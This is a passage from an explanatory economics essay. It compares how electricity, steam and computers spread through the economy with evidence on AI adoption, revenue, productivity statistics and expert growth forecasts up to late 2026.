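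### The surge of the 1920s

The table combines Devine's figures for motors with the productivity data he cites.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive power | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Most of the gain came in the 1920s, when the motors' share rose by only 25 percentage points, rather than before 1919, when it rose by about 48. If each new motor had added the same amount to output, most of the gain would have come in the earlier period. This timing is the best evidence that the gain depended on how factories used their motors.

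According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause must have been something that most factories shared. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, but then rose by half.

Electricity was probably not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and laws passed in the 1920s kept it low. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to use labour better, and they began to hire more carefully and keep people longer. David and Wright think the surge needed both electricity and the change in the labour market.

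British factories electrified later than American ones and under different conditions. Their productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before World War I to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, a much smaller gain than in the United States. David and Wright suggest that British schools and training suited the new factories less well. But Britain matched the United States in its use of motors by the end of the 1930s, and David and Wright think it caught up quickly because it didn't have to repeat the pioneers' mistakes.

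### Steam took even longer

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, and railways accounted for about two thirds of that. The peak came at least 80 years after Watt's patent, a delay twice as long as electricity's.

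Steam power was slow to raise productivity largely because the early engines were expensive to run. Reorganisation can't explain most of this delay, since Devine points out that factories switching from water to steam didn't need anything like the redesign that electricity later required. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a unit of steam power cost as much in 1830 as in 1800, and water remained cheaper for many owners. High-pressure engines used less than half as much coal as Watt's, but they became economical in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the 1840s. By 1870 the cost of steam power had fallen by about 60%.

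Steam engines, like early tractors, spread slowly because they were not yet good or cheap enough. Steam engines took most of a century to become cheap, while the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a July 1987 *New York Times* review of a book on American manufacturing, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the Solow paradox and argued about it for more than a decade.

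David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, suggested that computers might be following the same path as electric motors. In 1899, almost two decades after Edison began selling power, American factories got less than 5% of their drive power from electric motors, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Someone looking for electricity's effect on productivity that year would also have found little.

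Other economists thought that computers were overrated, or that official statistics missed much of what they did. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several explanations, including the simpler one that computers were not really everywhere, since they made up a small share of the economy's capital. Crafts doubts that there was much of a paradox. On the estimates he uses, computers, software and telecoms equipment added 0.68 points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Growth was slow in those years because its other sources had weakened.

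Productivity growth then rose sharply for about ten years. The figures below come from Chad Syverson's 2017 article *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*.

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

If growth had stayed at 2.8% after 2004, output per hour in 2015 would have been about 18% higher. GDP largely leaves out the value users get from free digital services, such as online search and social media, but Syverson finds that this value was far too small to account for the missing output.

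It isn't clear how much of the rise came from reorganisation. In the data that Crafts cites, labour productivity grew 0.89 points a year faster in 1996–2001 than in 1991–1995. The contribution from making computers and related equipment more efficiently, and from other firms buying more of them, rose by 0.92 points, slightly more than the whole increase. If firms had mainly been finding better ways to use their computers, productivity growth outside the computer industry should have risen too, but it fell slightly. But a 2001 study by the McKinsey Global Institute found large gains in retail and wholesale trade, and attributed much of the improvement in retail to Walmart's methods and to rivals copying them.

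Electricity and computers also differed in how long the gains lasted. David and Wright credit the changes of the 1920s with starting an era of high growth that continued into the 1970s. The computer boom lasted about a decade. A forecaster who expects AI to repeat the history of general-purpose technologies therefore has to choose between very different histories. David and Wright warn against using the comparison with electricity this way. They think it shows only that a few disappointing years prove little, not that a surge must follow.

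### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort the statistics, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm builds a machine for its own use, statisticians count the machine as output that year and as capital afterwards. But if the firm puts the same amount of work into developing a better process, they usually count neither the process nor its later contribution.

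In a hypothetical insurance office, 100 people settle 100,000 claims a year. The office buys an AI system and moves five of them to redesigning the work around it. The redesign takes two years, during which the other 95 people settle 95,000 claims a year. The five then return to their old jobs, and each person can settle 10% more claims than before.

The last column of the table counts the redesign as an investment. The five people's work is worth the 5,000 claims a year that they would otherwise have settled. In total the new process costs ten years of one person's work. If it lasts ten years, the office uses up the equivalent of one extra worker a year. (The table leaves out interest and the price of the AI system.)

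| Stage | Claims settled per year | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| During the redesign | 95,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Afterwards | 110,000 | 1,100 | 1,089 |

A statistician would report that productivity fell by 5% and then rose by almost 16%, when it actually stayed the same and then rose by about 9%. On a chart, measured productivity dips before it climbs, a little like the letter J.

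In a whole economy, firms start and finish such projects at different times. The error in measured productivity growth is then roughly:

error = (k × growth of hidden capital) − (i × growth of hidden investment)

Hidden investment is uncounted work on new processes and skills, and hidden capital is the stock of processes and skills it creates. Suppose hidden investment is 2% of output and grows by 50% a year, while hidden capital earns 1% of output and grows by 30% a year. Measured growth is then 0.7 percentage points too low. If hidden investment later levels off at 5% of output, growing by 2% a year, while hidden capital earns 8% of output and grows by 10% a year, measured growth is 0.7 points too high.

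Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate hidden capital from share prices. If investors value firms with many computers at far more than the computers cost, the firms presumably own something else valuable, such as good processes. After correcting for hidden capital connected with computer hardware and software, they conclude that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figure. This method could overstate hidden capital, because a high share price can also reflect a lack of competition or investors' mistaken optimism.

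Even if the correction is right, it can't explain why growth slowed after 2004. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of that year. The increase to 15.9% adds only about 0.3 points a year to growth, while labour productivity growth fell by 1.5 points.

The J-curve is also hard to test while an economy is in the dip, because weak productivity figures are compatible with a large future gain but are not evidence for one. If the insurance office's redesign failed, its output would fall by the same 5% for two years and then return to 100,000 claims. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, expected computers to bring a strong recovery in productivity, but acknowledged that firms making such a change can waste a lot of effort on approaches that don't work.

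### How AT&T replaced its telephone operators

Factory electrification involved thousands of owners, toolmakers and power companies. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, could decide almost alone whether to automate its exchanges, yet automating them still took about sixty years.

In the early telephone system, a caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the two lines by hand. Inventors had developed automatic switches by the end of the 1880s, and some of AT&T's smaller rivals soon installed them. Operators at one time made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the company began replacing them on a large scale only in 1919. About 60% of its telephones had automatic service by 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978.

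James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021) that AT&T had built much of its business around its operators, whose work included keeping billing records as well as connecting calls. To replace them, AT&T had to give customers dial telephones and teach them to dial, change telephone numbers and find new ways to charge for calls. Engineers also had to adapt the switches to a network that still contained many manual exchanges.

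Cost mattered as well. In a small town, one operator could reach every line on her switchboard. A large city had many exchanges, and a call between two of them needed an operator at each end, so manual service became more complicated and expensive as the city grew. Automatic switches paid for themselves in big cities first, so they spread to smaller places only later, as the equipment improved and the number of telephones grew.

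AT&T had little competition for most of this period, and a company with strong rivals might have moved faster. Still, the case counts against the expectation that a task will disappear from the economy soon after a machine can do it. Connecting a call was a narrow, repetitive task, and a single company with plenty of money and engineers controlled almost everything the change required.

### Would AI need as long?

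The main argument for a long delay is that AI, like the electric motor, is worth much more to a firm that reorganises around it. In the insurance office, employees could use AI to write letters and change nothing else, much as the Taftville mill attached a motor to its old shafts. To gain more, the office might have to decide which claims need a person, and then change its forms, jobs and contracts with repair shops.

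The usual reply is that AI could do much of this redesign work itself. Suppose AI reduced the insurance office's redesign from ten years of one person's work to one. The office would lose 1% of one year's output, instead of 5% a year for two years. Some electricity companies gave factory owners similar help. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to provide the engineering work for free.

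The history of electrification suggests that a shortage of good designs caused only part of the delay. By 1895, engineers had already proposed giving each machine its own motor, about 25 years before this became the usual system. An AI that drew up perfect factory plans in 1895 would not have made electricity cheap or made it worthwhile to demolish a sound building, but it might have helped toolmakers redesign their machines sooner.

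Office work has fewer obstacles of this kind. If a factory building lasts forty years and its owner reorganises only when replacing it, about a quarter of factories change in a decade. A firm that replaces its software every five years can reorganise much sooner, without a new building. This is a good reason to expect AI's gains in offices to take less than the forty years electricity took. It doesn't apply to construction sites, hospitals and factories, where much of the work depends on long-lived buildings and equipment.

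AI also can't do all the reorganising in an office. It can write a new procedure in minutes, but the office may need months of real claims to find out whether the procedure treats customers fairly and catches fraud. Employees may resist a change that costs them money, as the cutters in Sialkot did, and managers have to decide who loses a job or a budget. AT&T's customers had to learn to dial, and a company that automates its service today depends on what its customers will accept.

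New firms can avoid much of this because they have no old procedures to change. Some of the first factories to use group drive were new and designed around electric power. An insurer founded today could likewise build its whole claims process around AI. It would still need licences, capital and customers, so its effect on the economy would depend on how fast it grew. An insurer with 1% of the market that doubled its share every year would have half the market in less than six years. If it doubled every three years, which would still be fast for an insurer, it would take about seventeen.

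Established firms could shorten that time by copying the newcomers, as Britain copied American methods of electrification. They would skip the years of trial and error, but would still have to change their own contracts, jobs and computer systems.

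## How fast is AI spreading, and does it show in output?

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to about 22%. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about sevenfold, according to statements from its chief executive and a later press report. Neither figure measures how many people use AI or how much of their working time involves it. All four measures of AI's spread could rise without any increase in output.

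### People and working hours

OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. These figures are unaudited. They imply that the number of users doubled about every eight months until October 2025. At that pace it would have passed 1.2 billion by February, so growth had slowed considerably.

In the United States, half of adults used generative AI outside work in November 2025, up from 36% in August 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The share of workers using it in their jobs rose from 33% to 41%.

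Most of these workers use it lightly. Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and colleagues, who run the survey behind those figures, found that 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that the figure was 12.6% a year later. In a November 2025 article, Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used generative AI in 5.7% of all working hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Workers reported saving time equal to 1.6% of all working hours.

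### Firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses said they had between December 2025 and May 2026. In July, the share was about 22%.

These numbers can't be compared with earlier ones because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI used "in producing goods or services", and now it asks about AI in any business function. On the old question, adoption had grown by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in a year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. Much of the later jump to 18% therefore came from the new wording.

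Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the survey's results for late 2025 and January 2026, the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers. But 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions that the survey now covers. In early May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

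Other surveys produce much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI*, by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covered executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 78% of the American firms surveyed used AI, counting older machine-learning software for processing data. Goldman Sachs surveyed small firms that had been through its training programme, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) notes that these firms don't represent small firms in general. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* separates firms that have ever used AI from frequent users.

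| Survey | What it counts | Share of US firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau, July 2026 | Any use in the past two weeks | 22% |
| *Firm Data on AI*, winter 2025–26 | Use of any AI technology | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Any use | 86% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | AI fully part of core operations | 15% |
| PYMNTS | Has ever used AI | 88% |
| PYMNTS | Frequent use | 44% |

The Census figure is the best of these for tracking change, because its sample represents all employers. But it is a poor measure of how much work is done with AI, because it counts a firm with one occasional user the same as a firm that uses AI in most of its work.

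### A logistic curve through two points

On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters rises by the same amount every year. In the Census survey, that ratio was 18 to 82 in November 2025 and 22 to 78 in July 2026, so its logarithm rose by 0.25 in eight months, or about 0.38 a year. Going from 10% to 90% adoption requires a rise of 4.39, which would take about 12 years at that rate if every firm eventually adopts AI. That would be somewhat faster than the 15 to 30 years most innovations took, but about a third as fast as hybrid corn in Iowa. Adoption would reach half of all firms in late 2029 and 90% in 2035.

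This result is only an illustration, because small changes in the assumptions alter it a lot.

| Assumption | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| 18% to 22% in eight months, every firm eventually adopts | 12 |
| The true figures were 17.5% and 22.5% | 9 |
| The true figures were 18.5% and 21.5% | 16 |
| Only half of firms ever adopt | 9 |
| Only 30% of firms ever adopt | 5 |
| The old Census question, 5.7% to 9.6% in a year | 8 |
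| British executives, 61% to 71% in about ten months | 8 |

The British figures come from an earlier round of *Firm Data on AI*, which *High hopes* (klementoninvesting, 2026) compares with the latest round. Rounding alone puts the answer anywhere between 9 and 16 years, even before accounting for sampling error. Two data points also can't show whether growth follows a logistic curve. In November 2025, an *Economist* article that Mint republished called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy" because adoption had levelled off or fallen in several surveys. Adoption then rose again in 2026.

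Even a perfect sample would not show how much firms use AI. The share of firms using AI could reach 90% in 2035 while AI did very little of their work. Or the share could stay low because most small firms never used AI, even if it transformed a few large employers.

### Money

OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion, although an August report had said only that it was above $40 billion. Amodei put Anthropic's 2025 figure at $9 billion to $10 billion, and Reuters reported, citing a single source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. None of these figures is audited. An annualised figure is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it overstates what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year.

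If the latest reports are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year. The Mint article put the whole industry's AI revenue at about $50 billion in late 2025, and cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that technology companies need around $650 billion a year to justify their planned investment. Revenue has grown very quickly, but it would have to grow almost fivefold from $135 billion to reach that level.

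AI companies' revenue can rise much faster than the number of firms using AI because existing customers buy more. At the company described next, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Revenue is therefore a better measure of how heavily firms use AI than the Census question. But this revenue is a cost to customers, and reflects what they hope to gain rather than what they have gained.

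### From more code to more software

Programmers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually check before merging them into the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The engineers had no spending limit on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

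The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. He et al. think those methods miss gains that build up with use.

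Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and doubled only after about nine months. It rose by 44% in code that the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older code, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The company allowed the same tools for both, so the difference fits Patel's view that AI is held back more by missing abilities than by company procedure.

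Code review became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers did not undo changes more often than before, but that is a weak test of quality, and He and colleagues could not measure whether customers got a better product. They consider the company an unusually favourable case and its results an upper bound for the industry.

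Spending on the coding tool per pull request also rose more than tenfold, but at about $19 in April 2026, it was still small compared with a programmer's pay.

In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives this result if coding takes about 36% of the time needed for a release. Making coding 2.8 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged speeds up the release by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8), or 1.3. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough, because 180% is the largest effect in the study and programmers may have used AI on projects they never meant to release. The flat downloads are a separate problem, since users have limited time to try new software.

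### What executives and employees report

In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, because if every firm in an industry cuts costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. The flat figure also doesn't show whether the gains grew at firms that already had them.

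In *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. Executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the following three years, and American executives expected 2.3%. They may not be well placed to judge, since they used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% never used it.

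American executives in another survey were more positive, but Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. Those gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, not from lower costs. Companies also increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), though investors' enthusiasm for AI gives them a reason to do so.

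Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%.

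This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not change these jobs much. It is weaker evidence about output, because an employee can get more done without earning more. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much. Controlled trials found larger time savings, but they measured tasks chosen because AI could help with them. A teacher who halves the time she spends writing worksheets saves only 3% of her week if worksheets took up 6% of it.

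### Do US productivity figures show an AI effect?

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

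Some economists credit AI with part of the recent growth in productivity. Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025 and that the economy was starting to benefit from its investment in AI. In a March update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas also saw signs of AI's effect in newly revised figures. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, put AI's contribution at about half a percentage point in total since 2019, which is less than a tenth of a point a year.

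The timing of the faster productivity growth doesn't fit a large AI effect. Syverson (2026) dates its start to the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT came out and while investment in AI was still small. The latest official figures, in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), show that productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, while AI use was rising. AI may have started to contribute during this period, but something else must have caused most of the initial improvement.

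Philip Luck proposes one such cause in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. During the pandemic, many firms kept more staff than they needed because they expected demand to recover. A firm that employs 105 people to do the work of 100 can raise output per worker by 5% by not replacing the next five who leave. Luck found that working hours later grew most slowly in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted slower growth in hours or faster growth in productivity.

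Luck's industry data on productivity end in 2024, so they can't rule out an effect in 2025 or 2026. But he cites a measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. Fortune (2026) points out that labour productivity also sped up before total factor productivity in the mid-1990s, at the start of the computer boom. Luck replies that output was accelerating then, whereas recently firms have mostly held output growth steady with fewer hours.

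Comparing industries hasn't settled the question either. Syverson found that productivity growth improved more in sectors that use more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. It is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity growth improved a lot despite little use of AI, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping an inconvenient sector is not good statistical practice. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) finds no clear divergence in productivity trends between industries grouped by their exposure to AI. Both studies, like *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), conclude that any effect on the whole economy is uncertain or small so far.

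Surveyed workers said they saved 1.6% of hours. If employers had turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would have grown about 0.6 percentage points a year faster between late 2022 and August 2025. Executives' survey answers imply about 0.1 points. Annual growth can easily change by a full point for other reasons, so a real effect in this range might not stand out. The J-curve could also hide some of the gain.

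### Building data centres also raises GDP

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it productively, because data centres and the computers in them count as investment. Furman calculated in 2025 that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. The 92% figure includes a lot of ordinary software and office computers and doesn't subtract imports, so it isn't AI's share of growth, though people often quote it that way.

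Imports greatly reduce how much AI investment adds to American GDP. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $7 billion on chips and servers from Asia. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7 billion, so GDP rises by only $3 billion. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025 once imports were subtracted.

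Soto and colleagues made a similar correction, adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers and then adjusting for trade. They found a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but it varied greatly from quarter to quarter, and imports often cancelled much of it. No single estimate of AI's share of growth is reliable, because the result depends on which software counts as AI and how much of the equipment is imported.

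Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spend $400 billion on data centres one year and the same amount the next, the second year's spending keeps GDP higher but adds nothing to its growth. The singularity view predicts a lasting acceleration, so a construction boom would support it only if the new computers went on to raise output elsewhere.

### Which predictions held up?

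| Forecast | Results that fit it | Results that count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singularity view | AI revenue and coding activity grew very quickly | Releases of software rose much less than coding |
| Amodei | Revenue grew several-fold while many organisations lagged | The share of firms reporting profit effects did not rise |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Many people use AI, but for few working hours | One company reorganised its code review within months |
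| Jones's weak links | Faster coding moved the bottleneck to review | AI soon took over much of the reviewing |
| Cowen | Executives expect about half a point of extra productivity growth a year | Finance, a heavily regulated sector, is among the leading users |
| Acemoglu | Executives report past gains of about 0.1% a year | AI use has already spread beyond the share of work he expected it to change |

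The evidence is most direct against Acemoglu, whose assumed pace of adoption now looks too slow. He expected AI to change 4.6% of work within ten years, but by August 2025 American workers were already using it in 5.7% of their hours. His productivity forecast could still be right, because using AI for an hour of work isn't the same as profitably automating that work.

The singularity view has hardly been tested, because its fast phase begins only after AI can do AI research without people. Its supporters can say that current systems need human reviewers but later ones won't. The results do count against a weaker claim sometimes made about today's AI, that much faster coding will soon produce a similar increase in useful software.

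The five to ten years Amodei described haven't started either, but there is already mixed evidence on his account of how organisations behave. He described large companies as slower than start-ups, whereas the Census Bureau finds the highest rates of AI use among large firms. But a company with 10,000 employees counts as a user if one department has a chatbot, so the rate for large firms can be high while most of their staff work as before.

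Many people have access to AI but use it lightly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But growth in spending suggests that the heaviest users are rapidly increasing their use, which an average over all workers can hide. Furman guesses that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, while most have barely started and some are less productive for now because staff are busy experimenting. If he is right, how quickly the gains spread depends on how easily other firms can copy that tenth.

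Code review, the most important case for the weak-link argument, supports Jones's claim that speeding up one task shifts the limit to another. Yet AI then took on most of the reviewing in less than a year, whereas firms have in the past automated 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year. The company may yet find faults that its AI reviewers missed. Review is also close to coding, so the same speed is much less likely in fitting heat pumps or caring for patients.

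## What do surveyed experts and financial markets expect?

Economic data up to late 2026 fit several of the forecasts about equally well. Expert surveys and market prices provide another kind of evidence because they reflect what informed people expect. Karger and colleagues found that economists expect AI to improve a lot by 2030 and the US economy to keep growing at close to its usual rate. Investors' expectations are harder to infer because interest rates depend on many things besides AI.

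### Who answered the survey

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They took about eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

Even so, about 97% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted did not complete the survey. Only two of the 69 economists who took part came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The 69 were also younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers by experience and region changed little, but can't correct for other differences, such as interest in AI.

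Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
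| Programming | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance programmer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Economists therefore put 61% on moderate or rapid progress. All four groups considered the rapid scenario the least likely.

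### What they expect for growth

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth. The last column shows the range of the middle half of each group's forecasts for 2045–2049, assuming rapid AI progress.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Growth, 2045–2049, if rapid | Middle half, if rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
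| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

AI experts disagree with each other far more than their median differs from the economists'. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them expect growth of about 3% or less and another quarter expect 10% or more. The typical economist is also unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for that scenario. No group's median is close to 30%. According to Karger and colleagues, the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001.

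Economists most often cited the slow and uneven diffusion of AI to explain their forecasts. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

Slow diffusion explains the growth forecasts for 2030 better than those for the late 2040s. By then, in the rapid scenario, robots able to work in any factory would have existed for at least fifteen years, and most successful technologies are in wide use after that long. Part of the explanation is that economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall in this scenario, from about 59% in 2030 to 55% in 2050, which takes almost 0.4 percentage points a year off growth. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

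### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues split the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
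| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement among economists accounts for only about a sixth of the total variation, and almost all of it is about how AI would affect growth. Roughly 5% of the variation is between scenarios, and nearly all of that 5% comes from each economist's own uncertainty. A line quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* wrongly attributes it to disagreement about AI capabilities.

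The 0.3% is so small partly because economists think rapid progress would make little difference to growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, roughly the bottom and top quarters of the sample. If both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both thought it would raise growth from 2% to 30%, their forecasts would differ by more than 3.6 points.

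Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects published forecasts by economists and others. Karger and colleagues quote him as concluding that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and less about how fast it will spread or how well it can replace human work.

Cunningham's explanation fits some well-known published forecasts, which assume different kinds of AI. Acemoglu's very low estimate concerns near-term systems, while Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can do most or all human work. The survey is better evidence of what economists expect when they consider the same AI. Even so, two people who chose the rapid scenario may have pictured different systems, one barely past the threshold and the other far beyond it. Karger and colleagues accept this but think it made little difference,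 because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

### How well has the survey aged?

AI has advanced a good deal since February 2026, and experts have a record of underestimating its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, said later in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the survey's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

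Experts were becoming more confident about AI by the time the survey closed. Another panel, surveyed between 9 February and 2 March 2026, included 54 economists, whose median probability for the rapid scenario was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. Yet the panel's median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5%, and its forecast for 2045–2049 was 3.0%, compared with 2.5% in the main survey. The two samples contained different people, so changed opinions don't explain all of the difference.

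Correcting the experts' view of AI progress would therefore change their growth forecasts very little. If economists raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and changed nothing else, their expected growth for the late 2040s would rise by less than half a percentage point. It matters much more whether 3.5% is a good growth forecast for a world with rapid AI progress, and past benchmark forecasts can't show how good economists are at predicting that.

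One of the economists' adoption forecasts already looks low. The median economist expected people to use generative AI in 10.1% of working hours in 2030, or 24.2% in the rapid scenario. Bick and colleagues estimate that American workers had reached 5.7% by August 2025. At the pace of the previous nine months, they would pass 10.1% in late 2027.

### Two model-based estimates

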